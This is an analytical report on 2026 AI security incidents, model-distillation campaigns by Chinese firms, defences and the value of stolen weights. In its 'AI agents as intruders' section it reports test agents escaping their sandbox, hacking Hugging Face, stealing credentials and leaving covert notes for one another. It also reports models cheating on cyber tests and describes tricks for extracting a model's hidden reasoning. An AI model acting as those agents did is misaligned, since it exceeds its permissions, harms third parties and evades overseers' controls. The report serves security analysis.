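In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. They were a few contractors at firms that label data for the company, and they had exploited a flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about the risk report Anthropic published that August. The access stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

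Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It reported that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or got into its core networks. The contractors therefore had access to an unreleased model for two weeks and kept only any answers they had saved.

The same risk report disclosed a larger gap that involved no break-in. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic now thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got one of these jobs.

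Anthropic used another of its models to review the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from people testing the safeguards. Employees read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The setting that switched off the filters had also stopped flagged conversations from being recorded for review, which helps explain why the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed that it didn't know about.

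### AI agents as intruders

AI models acting on their own carried out the most serious break-in of 2026 at an AI company. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking challenge, and had turned down the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, having inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. They used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into part of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

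In August, OpenAI published the results of an internal investigation. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They had also obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They had used zero-day vulnerabilities to get onto the internet.

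The agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Programmers use "secrets" to mean passwords and keys that let one program log on to another, so these were probably not research secrets. But a human thief trying to reach the weights would look for them. The agents seem to have been looking only for the answers to a test. Such access would have been a strong advantage to someone using similar agents to steal the weights.

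OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, its staff saw an agent using an unauthorised messaging system and models going online without permission. The agents had discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, so that an agent in one test could continue the work of an agent in another. A security alert on 27 June pointed to the same method, but the responders allowed the test to continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its response was inadequate.

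How far this applies outside a laboratory depends on the safeguards. The versions of these models that OpenAI offers to the public have stronger protections against such attacks. An attacker who had stolen a model, or downloaded an open one, could remove those protections, so the test conditions may be a fair guide to what that attacker would have. Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

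OpenAI's agents weren't the only ones to break rules to finish a task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that every model it examined sometimes cheated in its cybersecurity tests by doing something forbidden or outside the task. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Most of this cheating was presumably far less serious than breaking into another company. But the security firm Xbow described a test in which it had forgotten to turn on its agent's restrictions. The agent broke into a system, stole credentials, and used them to map the target's internal chat service and probe its cloud accounts.

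### Spying on staff

OpenAI found a hidden recording device in one of its San Francisco offices on or around 30 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The article quotes a description of the device as "sophisticated". According to Leavy's *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (2026), it was apparently a $14 Chinese-made circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television.

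The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with installing the listening device, and OpenAI fired him. Officials believe he wanted to record conversations about the company's technology, according to *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (Associated Press, 2026). *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm, but a criminal charge is not confirmation. The Ding case is also a reason not to assume that a foreign government was behind it, because even with the evidence from a full trial, prosecutors there could not show that the thief meant to help a state.

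Whoever planted the device, the method fits what the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues feared most for research secrets. A microphone in a room where executives meet could pick up which methods work, which experiments failed and when the next model is due, but it couldn't capture model weights.

AI companies have begun to guard against espionage by states. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November Financial Times article on their precautions. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that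 houses its most advanced AI research.

Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on its national security advisory council. In its stock-market listing documents, the company told investors that people using false identities had already applied for jobs and that it expected more such applicants. It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. RAND had described both methods in 2024, reasoning mostly from other industries.

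The Financial Times article also covers a Russian charged with stalking employees of the data company Palantir, and an affair at the chip maker Nvidia. All this makes it likely that foreign states are interested in AI companies and their staff. It is much weaker evidence that any state has stolen anything, because a company that only feared theft might also hire former spies and build walls.

### How the cases came to light

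For an estimate of what remains hidden, the way each incident became known is as informative as what was lost.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | How long it had gone on |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | The leaker, by posting them | At most about a week |
| Mistral weights, 2024 | The leaker, by posting them | Unknown |
| Google supercomputer files | Google, after a later upload from China | About 19 months from the first upload |
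| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Anonymous insiders, through the press | Public more than a year after the break-in |
| xAI files, 2025 | xAI | Weeks |
| Claude Code source, 2026 | An outside researcher | Hours |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Early signs about two months before OpenAI's announcement |
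| OpenAI's code repository, 2026 | The researchers who broke in | Under three days |
| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |

In half of these cases, the company learned of its loss from an outsider or from the people responsible. A thief who took weights for private use would not post them on 4chan or write to the victim to claim a reward. Several of the remaining cases, including Ding's, came to light through bad luck or carelessness. Wrapping a board in toilet paper shows less skill than a first-rate intelligence service would have.

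A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it. OpenAI did so in 2023, and the public might never have known if two people hadn't gone to a newspaper. Companies now disclose more, as in Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, but they choose what to include. Even an honest statement that nobody took the weights can be wrong if the company's records are incomplete. Anthropic's missing filters went unnoticed for eleven months partly because the same setting had also stopped the record-keeping.

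The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence against theft by criminals or rival companies than against theft by intelligence agencies. Criminals would probably try to sell stolen weights, and each sale would create another chance of discovery. A rival company would want to offer the model to customers, some of whom might recognise it by its answers, as people recognised Mistral's. An intelligence agency could use its copy on a closed network for years to look for zero-days or read intercepted messages, and nobody outside would see the model's answers.

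## Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has left far more public evidence than weight theft, partly because every question passes through the victim's servers. A company that can get most of what it wants through distillation has less reason to steal the weights.

### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones, as Toner (2026) noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner is a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University.

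An outsider starts with a large set of questions about the skill it wants to copy, such as programming or mathematics. It sends them to the model that has the skill, called the teacher, and discards the poor answers, often using another model to score them. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

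Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of this kind of copying in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne published the review as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

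Distillers most want the teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer. The working shows the student how to solve a hard problem as well as what the answer is. Companies therefore usually hide the full version, and distillers try to trick the model into revealing it. *Adversarial Distillation*, by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), describes some less direct methods, such as asking the teacher to correct the student's working, or to grade the student's answers and explain the marks.

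How good the student becomes depends partly on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has for training. We expect the student to improve most at the kinds of task in the examples, but gains in general reasoning can spread to other tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges hardly touch those subjects. The teacher's filters and monitoring don't carry over, because they run on its developer's servers. The student also learns little of the teacher's trained refusals, because a distiller has no reason to collect them.

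Even a very good student model isn't a copy of its teacher. Two networks can give the same answers with entirely different weights, so even a perfect match on a million questions wouldn't reveal the teacher's weights or guarantee a match on the next question. The student may also lack skills that the questions didn't cover. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development, mainly by supplying training data, but can't be used to steal a model wholesale.

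Researchers once calculated a small part of a commercial model's weights from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues exploited the last step of a language model's calculation, in which the model multiplies a fairly short list of numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for every possible next token. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the short list, however varied the questions are. The team collected enough sets of scores to work out the length of the list and then the table, apart from a change of coordinates. They spent under $20 to recover this table for two small, old OpenAI models, whose lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.

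"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" estimated that extracting the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost under $2,000. The method recovers only that layer, which is useless without the rest of the network. It also needed detailed scores that the public interface revealed, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and blamed the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

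By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and called it the largest distillation attack it had measured. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The operators targeted the chain of thought of two Claude Opus models by adding an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of Qwen.

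Anthropic gave totals for five companies, but over different periods. Dividing each total by the number of days makes them easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
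| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP. If both counts are complete, the campaign averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 5 June until the end of July. That is below the reported peak, so the figures are compatible, but Anthropic may also have found traffic it had missed in June.

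SCSP points out that all these counts come from the provider. They also include more than training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it had already collected. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

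Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so the companies went through proxy services known as "transfer stations". These open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys. Some also save their users' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic, while MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. But many of the paying users have nothing to do with distillation. Lawfare mentions professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Even if every AI company stopped using transfer stations, these other customers would keep them in business.

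The US government made a broader accusation in September, in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch to another route when one provider blocks access. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They also test the quality of the answers to find out whether the American company is tampering with them.

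The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew about this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it. The government documents that Reuters reviewed fit the weaker claim. Chinese policy encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but the documents don't tell companies to distil American models.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These mistakes don't undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic's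 records support for five of the six companies, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied what and when.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

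Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June or from Reuters in November. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who told Global Times in June that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the distillers.

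The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a particular case. In July, American officials alleged that Moonshot had used distillation to build it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that there was no evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In September the three agencies said Moonshot had trained the model on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Moonshot may have both innovated and distilled other companies' models.

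### How much distillation helps

The three agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies want the answers, but it doesn't show how much the answers improve their models. A company may collect far more than it needs, especially if some of the API keys it uses are stolen and someone else pays for the usage.

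A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner's view is closer to theirs. She testified in April that the public evidence did not show how important distillation was. She thought it provided at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies could follow so closely. Just Security argues for sanctions against the distillers, and a large estimate of the benefit would help its case. But it also concedes that the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside, and probably varies with the ability in question, the student model's architecture and the training company's skill.

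Rough arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 151 billion tokens. Developers pre-train frontier models on several trillion words, so this would be at most a few per cent of the total. For fine-tuning, however, 151 million exchanges is about 14,000 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used. Exchanges in long programming tasks may contain far more than 1,000 tokens, and Alibaba presumably discarded a large share of all the exchanges. Distillation could therefore add very little to a model's general knowledge but a great deal to its reasoning and programming.

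The best evidence for a large benefit comes from Anthropic, which says its own experiments produced significant gains in reasoning, programming and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it is one of the few organisations that can run the experiment with real transcripts.

The timing is less favourable to the agencies' claim. SCSP reads a chart by Epoch AI as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 or later. So most of the catching up came before the distillation they describe, and the gap widened again while it was going on. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation. The timing is also only a weak test of the claim, because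 companies may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and they might have fallen further behind in 2025 without distillation.

A company that depends on distillation also depends on its rivals continuing to release better models and failing to block its access to them. The Shanghai researchers warned in their own paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

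Distillation probably gives a capable developer a real and cheap improvement in the targeted skills, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do.

### Defences and their results

For the risk report it published in August 2026, Anthropic tested two of its defences against distillation attacks. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker collected roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produced a real improvement in programming, hacking or biology (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

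One defence shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. The other covers the notes a model writes between the steps of a long task, for instance after running a program. A smaller model rewrites any note of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. An ordinary user still learns roughly what the model is doing, but a distiller gets less to train on.

To measure the defences' effect, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. By mid-July, Fable 5 was the only model with both defences, and a software bug had weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after its launch. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

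In September, Anthropic described campaigns to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. When Claude hides its reasoning, it returns a reference that lets the system look up the full text later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Another company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger attack. Others asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Editing the earlier part of a conversation is a common way to make a model reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from doing this with Fable 5.1.

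Stronger defences on one model can also lead distillers to switch to another. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu still got some of what it wanted. This is one argument for the agencies' advice that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers should share what they know about suspicious accounts.

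The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. Anthropic had already tried this with Fable 5 and dropped it in June. Researchers complained that hidden changes could corrupt their tests and other legitimate work (goargulaainews, 2026). Anthropic apologised and said it would instead openly switch suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. This is fairer to researchers flagged by mistake, but it also lets distillers know they have been detected, so they can try another account.

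### Whether distillation replaces theft

For a commercial rival, distillation is often a better option than theft. Just Security complains that it has cost the companies responsible almost nothing. It also produces a model they can sell or publish under their own name, whereas customers might recognise a stolen one. A rival that can get much of the benefit this way has less to gain from stealing the weights.

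In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation make it more expensive to use a model without safeguards, and so make theft comparatively more attractive. Suppose a stolen model would be worth $1 billion to a rival and a distilled one $600 million. Stealing the weights would then add $400 million, before subtracting the cost of the operation and the risk of getting caught. If better defences cut the distilled model's value to $200 million, the gain from theft would double to $800 million, even with the weights and their protection unchanged.

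Anthropic is surely right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown. Many companies that can run thousands of fake accounts couldn't break into a well-guarded network, and better defences against distillation won't change that. The argument applies mainly to companies that could get help from an insider or a state. Anthropic is vulnerable to such companies because its security standard for weights doesn't cover attacks by states. This is a good reason to heed Toner's warning to the Senate against concentrating on distillation and neglecting other threats.

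Distillation is a much poorer substitute for stealing the weights when the copier is an intelligence agency, because the model's owner can see the questions. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic found that they included surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu, from a user it thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed live passwords for a Russian government database. An agency that wanted to find zero-days or read intercepted messages would not want an American company to see its requests. It could distil the ability first and then use the distilled model in private, but that model might lack the advanced skills the agency wanted.

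Theft can also make distillation more effective. Someone who has the weights can read the full chain of thought and the model's score for every possible next token, and the developer can't summarise or paraphrase the output or ban their account. A company could secretly use a stolen model to produce training data, then sell only the student model trained on that data. Customers would be less likely to recognise the student than a direct copy.

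Rivals have the most reason to steal a model when the public can't use it at all. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected users. But restricted access can fail. Contractors had two weeks with Mythos Preview, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers distillation by far the most worrying use they could have made of it. Distillers can also get at some of Mythos 5's abilities through Fable 5, which has the same weights and stronger filters. Anthropic also has a model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company intends to use it only internally, so a rival couldn't distil it through fake customer accounts. To get its abilities, the rival would have to build an equally good model or get inside Anthropic.

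## How a stolen model would change competition

Stolen weights give an advantage only when someone runs them. Their value then depends on how the thief uses the model, how many chips they have, and how good a model they could have downloaded for free.

### From a file to a working model

To run the model, the thief needs software that splits the weights across many chips and coordinates their calculations. Free programs already do this for open-weight models, and competent engineers could probably adapt one if the stolen model had a familiar architecture. They would also need the tokeniser, a small file that records which fragment of text each token stands for. With the wrong tokeniser, the model would produce gibberish. A thief who took only the weights might spend weeks reconstructing the software and tokeniser, both of which would probably come with the serving code if that were stolen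 too.

The minimum number of chips follows from their memory:

chips needed = file size ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs 15 of these chips. Two ordinary servers of eight chips each would hold it, with a little room left for the text the model is working on. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that Moonshot published in November, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs 22 chips. GPT-5.5 would need about 140 at 16 bits per parameter, based on the central estimate of its size. Any sizeable state could get that many, even under export controls.

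Serving the public takes far more hardware. Suppose two servers running the 2-terabyte model generate 10,000 tokens a second in total across all users. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the software, but that would change every row of the table below in the same proportion.

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens generated per day | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
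| 200 AI agents working round the clock at 50 tokens a second each | 0.9 billion | 16 |
| 10,000 such agents | 43 billion | 800 |
| 100 million chatbot users at 10,000 tokens a day each | 1 trillion | 18,500 |
| 10 million programmers whose agents generate a million tokens a day each | 10 trillion | 185,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because they leave out the computing needed to process users' questions and assume that demand is constant throughout the day. An intelligence agency could put 800 chips in one building without attracting much notice, but a company that wanted to serve 10 million programmers would need a huge data centre, and might have to stop training its own models to free up the chips.

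### Secret uses

A stolen model suits spying and hacking, which need secrecy and few chips. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because the leading models were starting to give an advantage in hacking. Lohn added that Anthropic's Mythos wasn't available to try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do, and that AI companies also held information about thousands of newly found software flaws.

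We have one measurement of how much firms gain from access to such a model. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large American firms to find flaws in their own software. Its terms barred Chinese and Russian firms, which worked like an export control set by a company. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that the firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded firms.

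A Chinese agency with a stolen copy could have helped Chinese firms make up some of that difference. It could also have searched American software for the same flaws and exploited them before the owners fixed them. How much it gained would have depended on its staff, because somebody has to check each flaw and then fix it or build an attack around it.

Military work is another likely use of a stolen model. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications, which found that several institutions linked to the military had trained their own systems on the outputs of American models. This method, called distillation, takes fewer resources than theft, but its use shows that these institutions want what American models can do. With the weights, they could also train the model further on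 secret data.

A developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research, or as a starting point for further training. This would appeal most to a company that is some way behind. The leading American companies have little to gain from one another's weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score, 53. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. An American rival that stole it would gain five points for a few months and risk prosecution. The research that produced the model would be more useful to the rival.

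A thief could also sell the weights privately. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million but doubts that the weights have much financial value when open-weight models are so close behind. Only a few countries would be interested, and each sale would increase the risk of discovery.

An activist who thinks AI should be open might instead publish the weights. The owner would then lose its lead over everyone at once, without the thief gaining one. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this because it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned that they had stolen a leading American model.

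### Why public sale is the least likely use

A thief's one real advantage as a seller is having no training costs to recover, so it could charge less than the owner and still make money on each answer. But anybody who downloads an open-weight model has the same advantage. Willison gives the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Someone selling a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 could therefore charge more than Kimi's price only for that three-point difference.

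Some customers pay for a slightly better model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved, because the best closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks. But many of the biggest spenders are companies that want contracts, support and some assurance that the service will exist next year, and someone selling a stolen model can't offer much of that.

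Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. This argument is less convincing for China, which has large cloud companies. Banerjee allows one exception, a stolen model that the public can't yet get anywhere else. Even then, he expects the victim to release its own best model and win the customers back.

A better reason to expect a thief to keep a stolen model secret is that the developer might recognize it. A developer can train a model to give particular answers only to secret phrases, then try those phrases on any suspicious new service. A thief might remove these hidden responses with further training, but could hardly be sure of having found them all. Once the developer has proof, it can go to court and to its government. An intelligence agency that had been using the model quietly would then lose that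 secret, having gained only some subscription income.

A company could still sell a stolen model disguised as its own. Moonshot has already passed off some of Claude's replies as Kimi's. Anthropic could see this, but it would not see requests to a stolen copy.

### How much of a lead the thief would gain

Measured against what the thief could have downloaded, the lead in months is roughly:

lead at first use = gap between the best open-weight and best public closed model + any further lead of an unreleased model − time needed to get it running

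Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

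The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model has appeared since, so the gap has grown by a day every day. A theft is therefore worth least just after a major open release.

Other measurements give longer gaps, particularly in cybersecurity:

| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
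| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its three findings. For the latest, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the institute's own tests had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer. Epoch's later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

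The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and open-weight models may benefit more from this. If so, Raschka's three-month figure could be too low.

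These lags can make the difference seem smaller than it is. The average gap of four months in early 2026 equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

It's harder to know how far ahead unreleased models are, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by early June, according to Raschka's dates, the public could use Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. That suggests a lead of roughly two months, plus however long Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview before announcing it. The next table assumes three months for the unreleased model's extra lead and one month to get a stolen model running.

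| What the thief steals | Gap to open-weight models | Extra lead if unreleased | Time to get it running | Lead at first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model, for general use | 3 months | None | 1 month | 2 months |
| An unreleased model, for general use | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| A public model, for hacking | 6.5 months | None | 1 month | 5.5 months |
| An unreleased model, for hacking | 6.5 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8.5 months |

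The first row probably overstates the gain, since a thief could use the same model through false accounts. The third row overstates it less, because a public model's safeguards would block some of the hacking.

The thief's lead over open-weight models also shrinks by about a month each month if those models keep improving at the same pace. A thief that starts five months ahead would have no lead after five months, and its lead over that period would average two and a half months. To stay ahead, it would have to steal again. Banerjee thinks the victim would tighten its security after the first theft, so the thief might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

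*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. About five months later, anybody could download GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities. A spy who stole Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would have had a lead of about five months, minus the time needed to get the model running. That lead would have been valuable because Glasswing's participants were finding more than 10,000 flaws in important software during those months and had not yet repaired them all.

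### Where the estimate fails

The five-month estimate covers only how long the stolen model stays ahead, and the results of using it may last longer. An agency that uses those months to break into foreign networks may still have access years later, when the model is obsolete.

Research secrets also keep their value longer. At the pace of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, a thief who took eight months' worth of unpublished methods could get about twice as much training out of every chip. With a tenth of the victim's chips, the thief could train as if they had a fifth, until the methods became public or the thief's own researchers found them.

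Banerjee says the weights alone reveal little of this knowledge beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, which a thief might get it to repeat. A commenter on his post doubted that today's models are trained on such documents. But Banerjee also thinks that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets. If he is right, a theft of weights alone would be unusual, and the figures in the table above would usually be too low.

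The estimate could be most wrong if models greatly speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a company with an unreleased model that makes its research five times faster. A thief who used that model for five months would do work that would otherwise take 25 months. The thief would gain 20 months of progress, rather than a five-month lead that soon fades.

But a model may speed up only part of the work. If it makes writing code and planning experiments five times faster, researchers still have to wait for chips to run the experiments:

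overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not affected + share affected ÷ speed-up of that share)

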